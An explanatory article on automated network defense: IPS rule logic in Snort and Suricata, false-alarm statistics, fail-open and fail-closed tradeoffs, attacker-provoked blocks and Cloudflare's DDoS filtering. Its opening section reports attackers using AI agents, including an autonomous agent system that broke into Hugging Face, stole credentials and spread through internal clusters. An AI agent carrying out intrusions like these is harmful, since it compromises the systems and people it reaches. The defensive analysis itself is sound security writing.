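# Autonomous response in network defense: from fixed filters to automated judgment

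## What autonomous response does and how to judge its breadth

Autonomous response is a defensive action on a network, device or account that software takes without a person approving that particular action. The action may be as small as discarding one packet, the unit in which networks carry data, or as large as disconnecting thousands of computers from their company's network. People still choose the software, write or buy its rules and decide in advance what it may act on.

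Autonomous response grew out of intrusion detection, which began around 1980 when researchers started to automate the search through computer logs for signs of misuse. At first the software only issued warnings, and people did the rest. Several kinds of product now also act on the threats they detect. Intrusion prevention devices drop hostile traffic. Filtering services absorb denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, floods of traffic from many machines meant to make a service unreachable. Security suites isolate infected laptops and disable stolen accounts, and the newest systems use agents built on language models for part of the investigation. All of these products are described as autonomous response, but they differ enormously in how much they can do.

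### From event to action

An automatic defense works in a few steps. Sensors record events such as a login, a program starting, or a packet arriving from outside. Detection picks out the events that might belong to an attack. The system then reaches a verdict, which classifies an event or a group of related events as hostile or harmless, often with a score. An alert reports that verdict to a person, while an action changes something on the network.

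Most products combine two old methods of detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes signature detection as looking for signs of behavior defined in advance as undesirable, and anomaly detection as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. Signatures work quickly against known attacks but can miss slight variations. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a signature for malware in a file called "freepics.exe", which misses the same malware once the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags an accountant who works past midnight for the first time, and a patient attacker can increase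 his activity gradually until the system treats it as normal.

An intrusion detection system (IDS) only raises alerts. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) has the same detection abilities but can also try to stop an attack, usually because it sits directly in the path of the traffic. Administrators can usually turn off an IPS's preventive features, which makes it an IDS. Scarfone and Mell listed the ways an IPS can respond, and their list still fits most of the field. An IPS can stop the attack itself by ending a connection, blocking the offending account or address, or blocking all access to the machine under attack. It can reconfigure another defense, such as a firewall. It can also alter the content, for instance by removing an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest. The disruption these responses cause varies widely, from one recipient losing an attachment to every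 legitimate user losing access to a server.

Prevention did not bring better detection. TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006) is an early complaint that vendors had sold IPS products as the cure for false positives (legitimate events that the system treats as attacks), although the inspection logic was the same as in an IDS. Scarfone and Mell observed that reducing missed attacks usually means more false positives, and that many organizations accept the trade because analysts can sort the results afterwards. An IPS in blocking mode drops the traffic before anyone sorts the results, so a mistake does more harm than in an IDS.

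In larger organizations, alerts go to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors the organization's systems and responds to attacks. An analyst reads the alert, looks up what else the device or account has been doing and perhaps phones its owner. The analyst then either closes the alert as a false positive or begins containment, which means restricting a device, account or address to stop an attack from spreading. Part of the delay occurs because the alert typically includes only basic information, so the analyst has to open the detection system for the rest.

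### Why organizations let software act first

The case for responding without an analyst deciding each action rests on how quickly attackers move. Security companies track "breakout time", the time an attacker takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, drew on more than 750 cases and also timed a later stage, data theft. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached that stage in 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 the year before, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

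In many ransomware attacks, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, one group breaks in and passes the access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, in cases that Google's Mandiant division investigated. That figure measures only the hand-off, not the whole attack. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so a routine malware alert may be the last warning before the second group starts work. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

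Analysts look slow compared with these attackers. A common industry benchmark allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls this benchmark obsolete. It is a target, and it is unclear how many teams ever met it. Even a team that did could still be working on the remedy when the average attacker of 2025 moved to a second machine, and it would not have finished investigating when the quickest began taking data.

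AI has since pushed the pace further. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused the breaches Mandiant saw. By October 2026 Microsoft was warning that AI had cut parts of the attack after the initial break-in from days to minutes, as Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reported. Individual cases from the summer of 2026 give a sense of the range:

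| Case | Who reported it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion by a lone attacker using AI agents | Sygnia | 72 hours, for work that would have taken weeks |
| Enterprise network breached with the help of AI agents | Unit 42 | Under 10 hours |
| Intrusion by an agent of the China-linked group VAULT PANDA | CrowdStrike | 1,100 commands in 58 minutes |

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the first case, and *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the second. For the third, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, from a company conference with paid media coverage. That case averaged about one command every three seconds. Meyers added that CrowdStrike had tracked some 26 groups using agents in the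 previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. In late June 2026, a ransomware attacker whom the security company Sysdig calls JadePuffer used an AI agent for most of an extortion operation, from reconnaissance to the ransom note, though CyberScoop noted that the agent did not accomplish every step.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell automated defense, and each company chooses when its measurement starts and ends, so the figures can't be combined into a single "speed of attack". The best-documented AI-run intrusion also complicates the argument. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. But the intrusion lasted about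 four and a half days, with most of the activity in one of them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The security training institute SANS, working from the company's debrief, found that the alerts had fired over the weekend at too low a severity to page anyone. If they had paged someone, that person could have acted in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

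Automation's speed matters little against slow intrusions, where an attacker may have been reading email for months before an analyst responds. Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an attacker spends inside before anyone notices, was 14 days in 2025 across all cases and 122 days for espionage. The argument from speed therefore applies to fast ransomware, agent-run intrusions in their active phase, and denial-of-service floods that end before anyone has opened the alert. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also urged faster containment, with authorization given in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

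### Six questions about any automatic defense

How far a system has moved from a fixed filter towards open-ended judgment depends on several independent factors. Six questions help identify them.

1. What triggers the action? It may be an exact match with a known attack, a traffic count that passes a limit, a departure from normal behavior, a combination of signals, or a language model's reading of the evidence.
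2. What actions are available? Some systems can only drop a packet. Others choose from a menu, and a few can run arbitrary commands.
3. How much can one action affect? A single connection, a laptop, an account that opens forty applications and a company's whole network are different stakes.
4. How long does the action last? A block may expire by itself after some minutes or stand until somebody lifts it.
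5. What happens when the system fails, whether by crashing, by running out of capacity or by losing contact with the service that controls it?
6. Who can reverse the action, by what route, and how soon?

A system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Blackholing, for example, discards all traffic to an address under attack. Its trigger can be as simple as a traffic count and it has only one possible response, so in those two respects it is about as narrow as a defense can be. But its effect is broad, because it takes the address offline, which was the attacker's aim. Conversely, a system with a very loose trigger may do little harm if it can only slow one connection for five minutes.

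The sixth question, about reversal, is easy to neglect. Device isolation, which cuts a computer off from the network, normally leaves one link open to the security service so that an administrator can release the machine. If the software has disabled the administrator's own account, that administrator can't use the link. A written policy that "analysts can undo any action" doesn't establish how they would do so in the middle of the night or how long it would take.

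### Failing open and failing closed

When a protective system breaks, it either fails open and lets all traffic through, or fails closed and blocks all of it. Many machines have a harmless resting state, such as a factory press that can stop when it loses power. A network has no such state, because both letting traffic through and blocking it can do damage.

An IPS can sit in the path of all traffic between an office and the internet. Enterprise Networking Planet's *Network Intrusion Prevention Buyer's Guide* tells buyers to ask whether the device fails open, which means it lets all traffic through when it fails, to avoid disrupting the business. The business is then unprotected and may not know it. An attacker who can send more traffic than the device can inspect can in effect switch it off before starting the real attack. A device that fails closed blocks all traffic instead, which prevents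 this bypass but causes an outage. Connected describes the in-line IPS as a single point of failure because traffic stops if it crashes. An attacker who can crash it can cause an outage with a few malformed packets, and an ordinary software bug can do the same without an attacker.

Whether blocking all traffic or letting it through uninspected is worse depends on what the device protects. A payroll database may tolerate an hour offline better than an hour of exposure. The answer is less obvious for a hospital's patient records, since doctors need access to them and thieves may try to steal them. Engineers can ease this tradeoff in two main ways. They can install a second device that takes over when the first one fails, though both may fail together if they run the same faulty software. Or they can place the IPS outside the traffic's path, where it inspects a copy and sends reset messages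 to break hostile connections. A crash then doesn't interrupt traffic, but some hostile packets reach their target before the reset does.

Both terms describe a system that has stopped working, not one that is running normally with a bad rule. If a new IPS signature happens to match ordinary web traffic, the IPS has not crashed, so its fail-open setting does not apply, and it will keep blocking legitimate users until somebody removes the signature. Preventing that kind of error depends on the quality of the verdicts.

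### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare among the events a network produces, so even a very accurate, carefully programmed detector yields mostly false alarms. Statisticians call the failure to allow for this rarity the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied the concept to intrusion detection.

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Both numbers sound respectable. The detector raises 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms a day, and 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, false ones. Its precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, is

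precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because it can add at most a tenth of an alarm a day to the numerator. Everything depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
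| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

To be right 99 times out of 100, the detector may make one mistake in ten million harmless events, or one every ten days.

Axelsson's own example was a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. In the published tests of his day, the anomaly detectors he plotted missed the 1 in 100,000 requirement by at least a factor of ten, while the best signature-based system in a large US military evaluation came close. He doubted how well the signature-based system's result would carry over to real networks, partly because the evaluators appeared to have varied the attacks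 but not the background traffic, so the detectors were not tested on unfamiliar but harmless activity.

These tests are more than 25 years old, and detectors have improved, but they also have more data to judge. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more data without a matching rise in intrusions. CrowdStrike's threat hunters now analyze around seven trillion events a day across their customers, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026). If software judged each event by itself, an error rate of one in ten million would still produce 700,000 errors a day. Harmless behavior also looks more like an attack than it used to. CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (August 2026) found that AI agents on customers' machines set off 2.5 times as many leads for its hunters as manual activity did, which makes hostile automation harder to tell from ordinary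 automation.

Axelsson worried mainly about the person who receives the alerts. Research on power stations and paper mills suggested to him that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and then ignore it. Software that acts on its own detections has the opposite problem, because it keeps acting no matter how often it has been wrong. An analyst who distrusts the detector also serves as a second filter, which raises the precision of any action that follows. An organization that removes the analyst needs another way to achieve that precision.

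The usual way to improve precision is to combine signals. If two detectors with the same figures as above made their errors independently, and the software acted only when both agreed, the false-positive rate would drop from one in a thousand to one in a million. The detection rate would fall only to 98%, and precision would rise from 1% to about 91%. This is the statistical appeal of extended detection and response (XDR), security software that combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud services and can act on them. But independence is a generous assumption. When a system administrator runs a new script at night on two hundred machines, the login monitor and the file monitor may both flag the same harmless activity, so the second signal adds much less than this calculation implies.

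### When a wrong action is worth the risk

Automatic action can be justified even at low precision if a correct action prevents much more damage than a mistaken one causes. A smoke detector that is usually wrong is still worth having if a false alarm only means a minute outside.

Let p be the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack, B the damage that acting would avert if it does, and C the cost of acting if it does not. For alarms of one kind, p is simply their precision. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it beats doing nothing when

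pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If B is 100 in some unit of money or lost work, the loss from isolating an employee's laptop by mistake is perhaps 5, because someone loses a morning. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 5%. Shutting off the central login server by mistake loses 500, since nobody in the company can work, and the threshold rises to 500/600, or about 83%. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify isolating the laptop but too weak to justify shutting off the server. The detector in the worked example has 1% precision, which is too low even for the laptop. To break even, it would have to cut its false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 200 for the laptop and about 2 for the server.

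Besides acting or doing nothing, the software can usually ask an analyst, so the speed of the attack also matters. Let L be the part of B lost while waiting for an answer, and assume, in favor of asking, that the analyst is always right and that the analyst's time can be ignored. Asking is then worth p(B − L), and acting at once is better when p > C / (L + C). If ransomware will finish before the analyst opens the alert, L equals B and the laptop threshold stays at 5%. If the intruder is a spy who has already been inside for four months, L for an extra half hour may be only 1, which raises the threshold for the same laptop to 83%. An organization that applies one automatic policy to both will therefore act too late against the ransomware or too hastily against the spy.

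The rule also shows the value of a time limit. If an isolation ends automatically after ten minutes, reducing the harm from a mistake from 5 to 1, the threshold drops to about 1%, roughly the level the poor detector reaches. This overstates the gain somewhat, because a ten-minute isolation may also prevent less damage unless someone investigates during that time.

B and C are guesses in practice, and the formula has two flaws that better guesses would not fix. First, it treats p as a property of the detector, but an attacker who knows the trigger can set it off on purpose, for instance by forging traffic from a supplier's address so that the defense blocks the supplier. Second, it counts the harm from each action separately. If a faulty update leads the software to isolate 2,000 laptops in the same minute, the total harm is well above 2,000 times 5, because colleagues can no longer cover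 for one another and the help desk cannot release the machines as fast as the software locks them. A cap on the number of devices the software may isolate in an hour would limit that harm, but it would also let a real attack that spreads faster than the cap get ahead of the defense.

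## Intrusion prevention with Snort and Suricata

Rule-based intrusion prevention is the narrowest common form of autonomous response. The software drops traffic that matches a pattern someone wrote in advance. The two best-known open-source programs are Snort, which Martin Roesch wrote in 1998 and Cisco now maintains, and Suricata, which the non-profit Open Information Security Foundation develops. Both can either block traffic or only raise alerts, and their rule languages are similar. Cisco builds Snort into its commercial firewalls, so the default settings affect many companies whose staff have never written a rule.

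### The dispute over blocking

In June 2003 the research firm Gartner told companies to spend their money on good firewalls instead of intrusion detection. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, listed the firm's four complaints: false positives and false negatives, the burden of monitoring, a taxing incident-response process, and an inability to inspect traffic faster than 600 megabits per second. Gartner's analyst Richard Stiennon called detection systems "a market failure" and predicted that they would be obsolete by 2005. According to IT Business, he also doubted that learning about a hacker after the fact had any value.

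According to Golomb (2003), in *Recent Gartner Report on IDS/IPS*, Stiennon's report was titled "Intrusion Detection Is Dead - Long Live Intrusion Prevention". Stiennon was harsher on prevention products in the press release, where he described them as hyped and stalled. He expected firewalls to take over the work.

Roesch, whose company Sourcefire sold products built on Snort, said in eWeek's *IDS* that Gartner wanted to remove a layer of defense and was wrong to think detection could not improve. By September Gartner had softened its advice. TaoSecurity (2003) quotes a version in which Gartner told companies to keep detecting intrusions but not to buy stand-alone network detectors, because by 2006 most enterprises would use their firewalls for this.

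Gartner was roughly right that intrusion detection would move into firewalls, since Snort now runs inside Cisco's, but wrong that it would become obsolete. In 2007 Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* called these systems a necessary addition to the security of nearly every organization. It is still the official US guide; NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired it unfinished. Blocking addresses Stiennon's point about late warnings, but not Gartner's complaint about wrong verdicts.

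### A packet's path through Suricata

To block traffic, a sensor normally has to be inline, in the path of the traffic, rather than passively inspecting a copy. According to Suricata's *IPS Concept*, Suricata in this setup lets everything through by default except traffic that matches a blocking rule. Suricata's separate firewall mode instead drops everything by default except what a rule allows.

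Suricata's *Setting up IPS/inline for Linux* describes several ways to capture packets, the first step in intrusion prevention. Suricata can act as a bridge that copies packets from one network card to another, except those it drops. Alternatively, the Linux kernel can queue each packet and hold it until Suricata returns a verdict. In the bridge arrangement, an administrator can change one setting from "ips" to "tap" so that traffic still flows through Suricata but no rule can drop it.

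The next step is reassembly, which is needed because an attacker can split a telltale string between two packets. A passive Suricata sensor waits until the recipient has acknowledged the data before inspecting it. An inline sensor can't wait, because the recipient can't acknowledge data that the sensor is still holding. In inline mode, Suricata therefore inspects each new piece as it arrives, together with earlier pieces where possible, using a window that slides along the stream. The earlier pieces may already have reached the target, but blocking the last one often leaves the attack incomplete. This method is slower because Suricata scans much of the same data repeatedly.

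An attacker can also send two different versions of the same piece, hoping that the sensor reads one and the target reads the other. Suricata keeps the first version and rewrites the later one to match it, so the target receives what Suricata inspected.

Suricata then compares the result with its rules. A "pass" rule ends the inspection and lets the packet through, an "alert" rule only reports it, and a "drop" rule discards it and raises an alert. A "reject" rule does the same as "drop" but also sends the sender an error message, so the sender's program fails immediately instead of waiting for a reply.

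All of this works only if the sensor can read the traffic. Scarfone and Mell warned that network sensors cannot detect attacks inside encrypted connections, although some can examine how the two sides set up the encryption. An organization can place its sensor after the point where it decrypts traffic, or run detection software on the computers it wants to protect.

### One rule, field by field

Suricata's *Rules Format* explains the rule language with a harmless example that reports any web request from inside the organization for an address containing the word "rule".

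| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | Report a match and let the packet continue |
| `http` | Apply only to web traffic, whichever port it uses |
| `$HOME_NET any` | The sender is one of the organization's own addresses, on any port |
| `->` | Match traffic in this direction only |
| `$EXTERNAL_NET any` | The recipient is an outside address, on any port |
| `msg:"HTTP GET Request Containing Rule in URI"` | The text that the analyst sees |
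| `flow:established,to_server` | The two sides have completed a connection, and this data is going to the server |
| `http.method; content:"GET"` | The request asks for a page |
| `http.uri; content:"rule"` | The requested address contains these four letters |
| `fast_pattern` | Search for these letters first and check the other conditions only if they occur |
| `classtype:bad-unknown` | The category of the alert |
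| `sid:123; rev:1` | The rule's identification number and version |

An administrator can read this rule and work out exactly what will trigger it, which is the main attraction of signatures. But a precise rule can still match harmless traffic. If the administrator changed `alert` to `drop`, nobody in the office could open an unencrypted page about parking rules. The administrator must also set the `$HOME_NET` variable to the organization's addresses, and a wrong entry changes which traffic is matched by every rule that uses it.

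A rule can also drop traffic without raising an alert. Suricata's documentation includes a one-line example that does this to all incoming requests for SSH, the usual protocol for remote administration. This suits traffic that doesn't need alerts, but an engineer who later can't log in will find no alert to explain why.

Cisco has begun to supplement readable rules with SnortML, a machine-learning detector. Version 10.0 of its firewall software extends SnortML's coverage, and Cisco says the release protects against previously unidentified threats. The system's possible responses are as limited as before, but nobody can read a trained model line by line to see what will trigger it.

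### Which rules block by default

Most organizations write few of their own rules. They subscribe to a rule set, and the vendor's defaults largely determine what gets blocked. Cisco's research group, Talos, sorts Snort rules into four policies, and each rule has labels naming the policies under which it should drop traffic. One malware rule, for example, starts with "alert", but its labels make it drop matching packets under two of the four.

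Cisco publishes the selection criteria, using 2019 as the example year. The main criterion is a vulnerability's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Minimum score | Age of the vulnerability | Categories included regardless of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity over Security | 10 | This year or the two before | None |
| Balanced (the default) | 9 | This year or the two before | Malware control traffic, blacklists, SQL injection, exploit kits |
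| Security over Connectivity | 8 | This year or the three before | The same four |
| Maximum Detection | None | Any | Nearly all active rules with numbers above 10000 |

Each policy also includes the rules of the smaller policies above it. Snort (2013) gave the same score and three-year span for the smallest policy, so that policy's criteria have been stable. Talos still considers rules one by one and keeps some older ones that the table's criteria would exclude. It reassesses the policies every year so it can remove rules for aging vulnerabilities, but it doesn't always remove many if the product is running well.

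The current manual, Cisco's *System-provided network analysis and intrusion policies*, describes the same four policies without the numbers. It warns that the Security over Connectivity policy could drop legitimate traffic and that Maximum Detection could disrupt operations even more. Cisco's criteria reserve Maximum Detection for test environments, where Talos will not normally investigate false positives.

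These criteria select mainly for severity. In the break-even rule for automatic action, a high CVSS score raises B, the damage that a correct block averts, but it does not indicate p, the probability that a match is a real attack. A badly written rule for a severe vulnerability would meet the threshold as easily as a good one. Protection against false positives has to come from Talos's testing and judgment, and from the small number of active rules.

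### A rule that blocked Microsoft 365

On August 10, 2022, staff at companies with Cisco's Meraki firewalls could not connect to some Microsoft 365 services. The cause was a new Snort rule, number 1-60381, for a vulnerability that could let an attacker take Microsoft's web server software offline, but the rule also matched ordinary Microsoft traffic. According to iTnews' *Meraki firewalls blocked Office365 traffic as attempted intrusion*, Meraki told customers that Snort was "correctly protecting your networks", while Microsoft reported that disabling the rule brought immediate relief.

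Administrators worked out the error themselves. In the forum thread *IPS Snort Microsoft Windows IIS denial-of-service attempt*, one reasoned that the alerts had to be false because his own clients were being cut off from his own services, his other security tools raised no alerts, and sites with different intrusion prevention products had no such trouble. He exempted the rule. Another switched the whole system to detection only, but switching it back to prevention broke things again after five minutes. The blog post *Outlook Teams OneDrive Outage Windows IIS DOS Attempt* reported that Cisco Meraki disabled the rule at about 6:19 pm UTC that day.

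Both the customer and the vendor could reverse this block, and the customer could do it quickly once he knew which rule had caused it. But the customers who lost service had not chosen the rule, which reached them in an update. On Cisco's larger firewalls, an administrator can approve each deployment or let the system apply new rules automatically. Automatic deployment protects against new attacks sooner, but it also lets one faulty rule reach many companies on the same day.

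It is hard to establish how often such rules misfire. Cisco's criteria include a numerical target for speed (the Balanced policy is meant to run at 80% of a device's rated capacity) but none for false positives. Scarfone and Mell wrote in 2007 that error rates had historically been high and had generally declined, but they gave no measurements either. They explained that measurements are scarce because testing takes considerable resources, there was no standard method, and the results depend heavily on the network. In their example, an organization with 10 web server versions and 50 browser versions has 500 pairings, each of which may communicate a little differently. A false-positive rate measured at one company would therefore be a poor guide to the rate at another.

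### Trying rules out before they block

The standard precaution is to run a new system or rule without letting it act. Scarfone and Mell advised organizations to start with only a few sensors and to turn off their prevention features, because a new deployment is likely to produce many false positives. Some products have a simulation mode, which suppresses every action and records what the system would have done. The administrator can then correct the rules before they disrupt anyone's work.

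A trial only covers the traffic that occurs during it, so a two-week trial could miss a problem with a payroll transfer that runs once a month. Waiting is also risky when the rule covers a vulnerability that attackers may soon use. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-05-12* (2026), for instance, included a rule for a flaw in Windows Netlogon, part of the Windows login system, that could let an attacker run code remotely. An organization that had not yet installed Microsoft's fix might sensibly turn on blocking immediately and accept some risk of a Meraki-style mistake.

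Administrators can reduce the remaining false positives by switching off a single rule or adding a trusted machine to a whitelist (a list of things known to be harmless). Scarfone and Mell noted that administrators typically make these lists specific to a protocol. If a backup server sets off an alarm every night, an administrator might exempt its backup traffic, but exempting everything it sends would help an attacker who took it over. They also recommended checking the lists regularly, since an entry can remain after the reason for it is gone.

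Administrators can also turn off rules that protect software they don't have. Cisco's *Snort 3 Rule Recommendations* describes a feature that observes which operating systems and applications are running on the network, matches them to known vulnerabilities and suggests rules accordingly. Turning off the unneeded rules can prevent some errors with little loss of protection, if the software inventory is complete.

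### Overload and crashes

An inline system needs a policy for traffic that it cannot inspect. If Suricata takes packets from a Linux queue and then stops running, the kernel drops everything sent to that queue, and the connection stays down until an administrator restarts Suricata or removes the queue. A "bypass" option lets this traffic through uninspected instead. A "fail-open" option does the same when the queue is full because Suricata has fallen behind. *Implement/test "fail-open" option* (Leblond, 2012) proposed that Suricata support this second option for administrators who put a working network ahead of security.

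Suricata can also keep running but lose the ability to inspect some traffic, for example when it reaches a memory limit, fails to parse a message, or encounters a connection whose beginning it missed. Suricata's *Exception Policies* sets out the choices for these cases, which range from ignoring the problem to dropping the packet or the whole connection. When Suricata runs inline, it fails closed by default in most of these cases, dropping the connection, or just the packet if it can't act on the connection. This is meant to stop attackers from evading the rules by forcing Suricata into an error. An earlier edition of *Exception Policies* shows that version 6 ignored such conditions by default and that version 7 introduced the stricter setting.

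Suricata's stricter default can unexpectedly interrupt calls and downloads throughout an office after a routine restart. By then, it has missed the beginning of every connection already in progress, and it drops those connections unless the administrator has told it to accept them. Suricata also does not log these exceptions by default, so an administrator who sees connections failing may search for a faulty rule when the real cause is a memory limit.

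Cisco handles software and device failures separately. *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass*, a Cisco document, explains that the "Snort Fail Open" setting determines whether traffic passes uninspected or stops when the Snort process is busy or down. Hardware bypass covers failures of the device, including loss of power, by letting traffic flow straight between the two network ports. A Snort failure does not activate hardware bypass, so an administrator who sets up only hardware bypass may still have an outage when Snort crashes. Cisco does not support hardware bypass on devices that run as a pair, with one ready to take over from the other, so customers cannot combine these two protections.

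An attacker can cause some of these failures deliberately. In August 2025 Cisco disclosed a flaw in its firewall's intrusion detection that could let an attacker send the software into an infinite loop over the network, without logging in. Cisco rated the effect on availability as high. To counter deliberate overload, Scarfone and Mell recommended sensors that recognize heavy load early and then skip the full analysis for certain traffic or drop low-priority traffic. This at least lets the administrator choose in advance which traffic to skip or drop.

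### Blocks that an attacker provokes

The oldest objection to automatic blocking is that an attacker can use it to block someone else, such as a supplier, by forging their address. This is easy because the sender of a packet can write any source address on it. If an IPS makes the firewall block the source of every attack, one forged packet that matches a well-known signature is enough to cut off the supplier. If the attacker forges the address of the outside DNS server that the company uses to look up website addresses, its staff can no longer reach most websites.

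How easy it is to trigger a rule from a forged address depends on the protocol. Most web and email traffic uses TCP, in which the two sides exchange unpredictable numbers before any data flows. The reply goes to the forged address rather than to the forger, so he usually can't complete the exchange. The condition `flow:established` in the example rule is useful because a lone forged packet does not satisfy it. UDP, which carries most name lookups, has no such exchange, so a rule that matches a single UDP packet is easy to trigger from a forged address.

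The choice of response matters even more. If the IPS drops only the forged packet, the supplier loses nothing, because the supplier never sent it. The harm comes from blocking the address, which also stops the supplier's real traffic. An address doesn't reliably identify an attacker even when nobody forges it, since thousands of a mobile operator's customers may share one, and blocking it blocks all of them for what one did.

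Some products therefore block an address only temporarily after it has been a source of attacks. Expiry limits the harm from accidental blocks, but a determined forger can renew a ten-minute block indefinitely with 144 packets a day. A list of addresses that the system must never block, such as those of name servers and important partners, protects more reliably. The system should still inspect every packet from these addresses, or an attacker can forge one of them to get past the rules. Firewalls can also discard packets that arrive from outside with an inside source address, which must be false, but they can't recognize a supplier's forged address so easily. The same weakness affects any defense that an outsider can trigger at will, including those that lock an account after too many wrong passwords.

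## Filtering denial-of-service attacks at Cloudflare and Azure

Snort and Suricata compare traffic with rules that people wrote in advance. Large systems that filter denial-of-service attacks instead generate their own rules during an attack and delete them afterwards, usually before anyone has read them. Cloudflare, a US company whose network protects more than 20% of the web, runs one of the largest. Microsoft runs another to protect its Azure cloud.

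Denial-of-service attacks overwhelm their target with traffic. Some attackers use a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, cameras and home routers. Others send small requests to ordinary servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Network-layer attacks like these fill the victim's connection or overload its equipment with packets. HTTP attacks send more web requests than the web server can handle, and these can look much like requests from real visitors.

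Cloudflare (2026) estimates in its threat report for the first half of the year that an attack of just 100 megabits per second (Mbps) can overwhelm a server or website, and that one of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) can take most unprotected data centers offline. Attacks above 1 terabit per second (Tbps) strain even major internet infrastructure.

### How Cloudflare writes a rule during an attack

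Cloudflare's data centers, in more than 330 cities, announce the same IP addresses, so each packet travels to the nearest data center. This arrangement, called anycast, splits a flood from a worldwide botnet among many locations before any filtering starts.

In *A deep-dive into Cloudflare's autonomous edge DDoS protection*, Yoachimik describes how Cloudflare handles an incoming packet. A router passes the packet to a server, where a program called L4Drop handles it first. L4Drop runs in a part of Linux that processes packets before the rest of the operating system handles them. It drops the packet if it matches a rule for an attack already detected. It also sends a sample of the traffic to a second program, dosd (short for "denial of service daemon"), for analysis. Packets that L4Drop lets through continue to a load balancer, a firewall and finally the customer's service.

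An inline Suricata sensor can hold each packet until it decides whether to let the packet through. Cloudflare's software instead analyzes samples outside the traffic path, so ordinary packets don't wait. The first packets of a new attack therefore get through, and the network needs enough spare capacity to carry them until a rule is ready.

Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* lists the evidence that the software examines. For packets, it includes the addresses, ports, protocol and packet rate. For web traffic, it also includes the requested page, the browser type and the error codes that the customer's server returns. A sudden rise in error codes may mean that the server is failing under the load, which the content of the requests alone would not reveal.

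Next, dosd needs a description, or fingerprint, that matches the attack traffic but not the customers' traffic. sysdesign-wiki's *Defending the Internet* (2025) summarizes how it searched for one during a 7.3 Tbps attack. The program looked for header values that many sampled packets shared, combined them into many candidate fingerprints, and counted how many samples matched each. It then selected the one likely to give the best combination of effectiveness and accuracy.

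To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose that of 1,000 sampled packets bound for an online shop, 900 belong to an attack that bounces off thousands of DNS servers and 100 are legitimate.

| Candidate fingerprint | Attack packets matched (of 900) | Legitimate packets matched (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sent to the shop | 900 | 100 |
| All packets that use UDP | 900 | 40 |
| DNS replies over UDP that are exactly 1,400 bytes long | 900 | 1 |
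| The same, but only from one DNS server | 3 | 0 |

The 1,400-byte fingerprint is the best choice because it stops the whole attack and blocks only one legitimate packet. Adding the address of a single DNS server would let that packet through but stop almost none of the attack. Cloudflare gives the same reason for leaving the source address out of a fingerprint when an attack comes from many addresses. Leaving it out also prevents an attacker from using the rule to block someone else by forging their address.

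The real task is harder than the example because dosd has to use volume and unusual patterns to infer which packets are hostile. To limit false positives, it turns a fingerprint into a rule only when the number of matching samples passes a threshold. Thresholds vary by rule, and Cloudflare sets separate ones for its whole network and for each location.

Once traffic passes the threshold, dosd turns the fingerprint into a small program that L4Drop uses to discard matching packets. Detection and mitigation together take up to three seconds on average for network-layer attacks and up to 15 seconds for HTTP attacks. During the 7.3 Tbps attack, the system raised no alert and nobody opened an incident.

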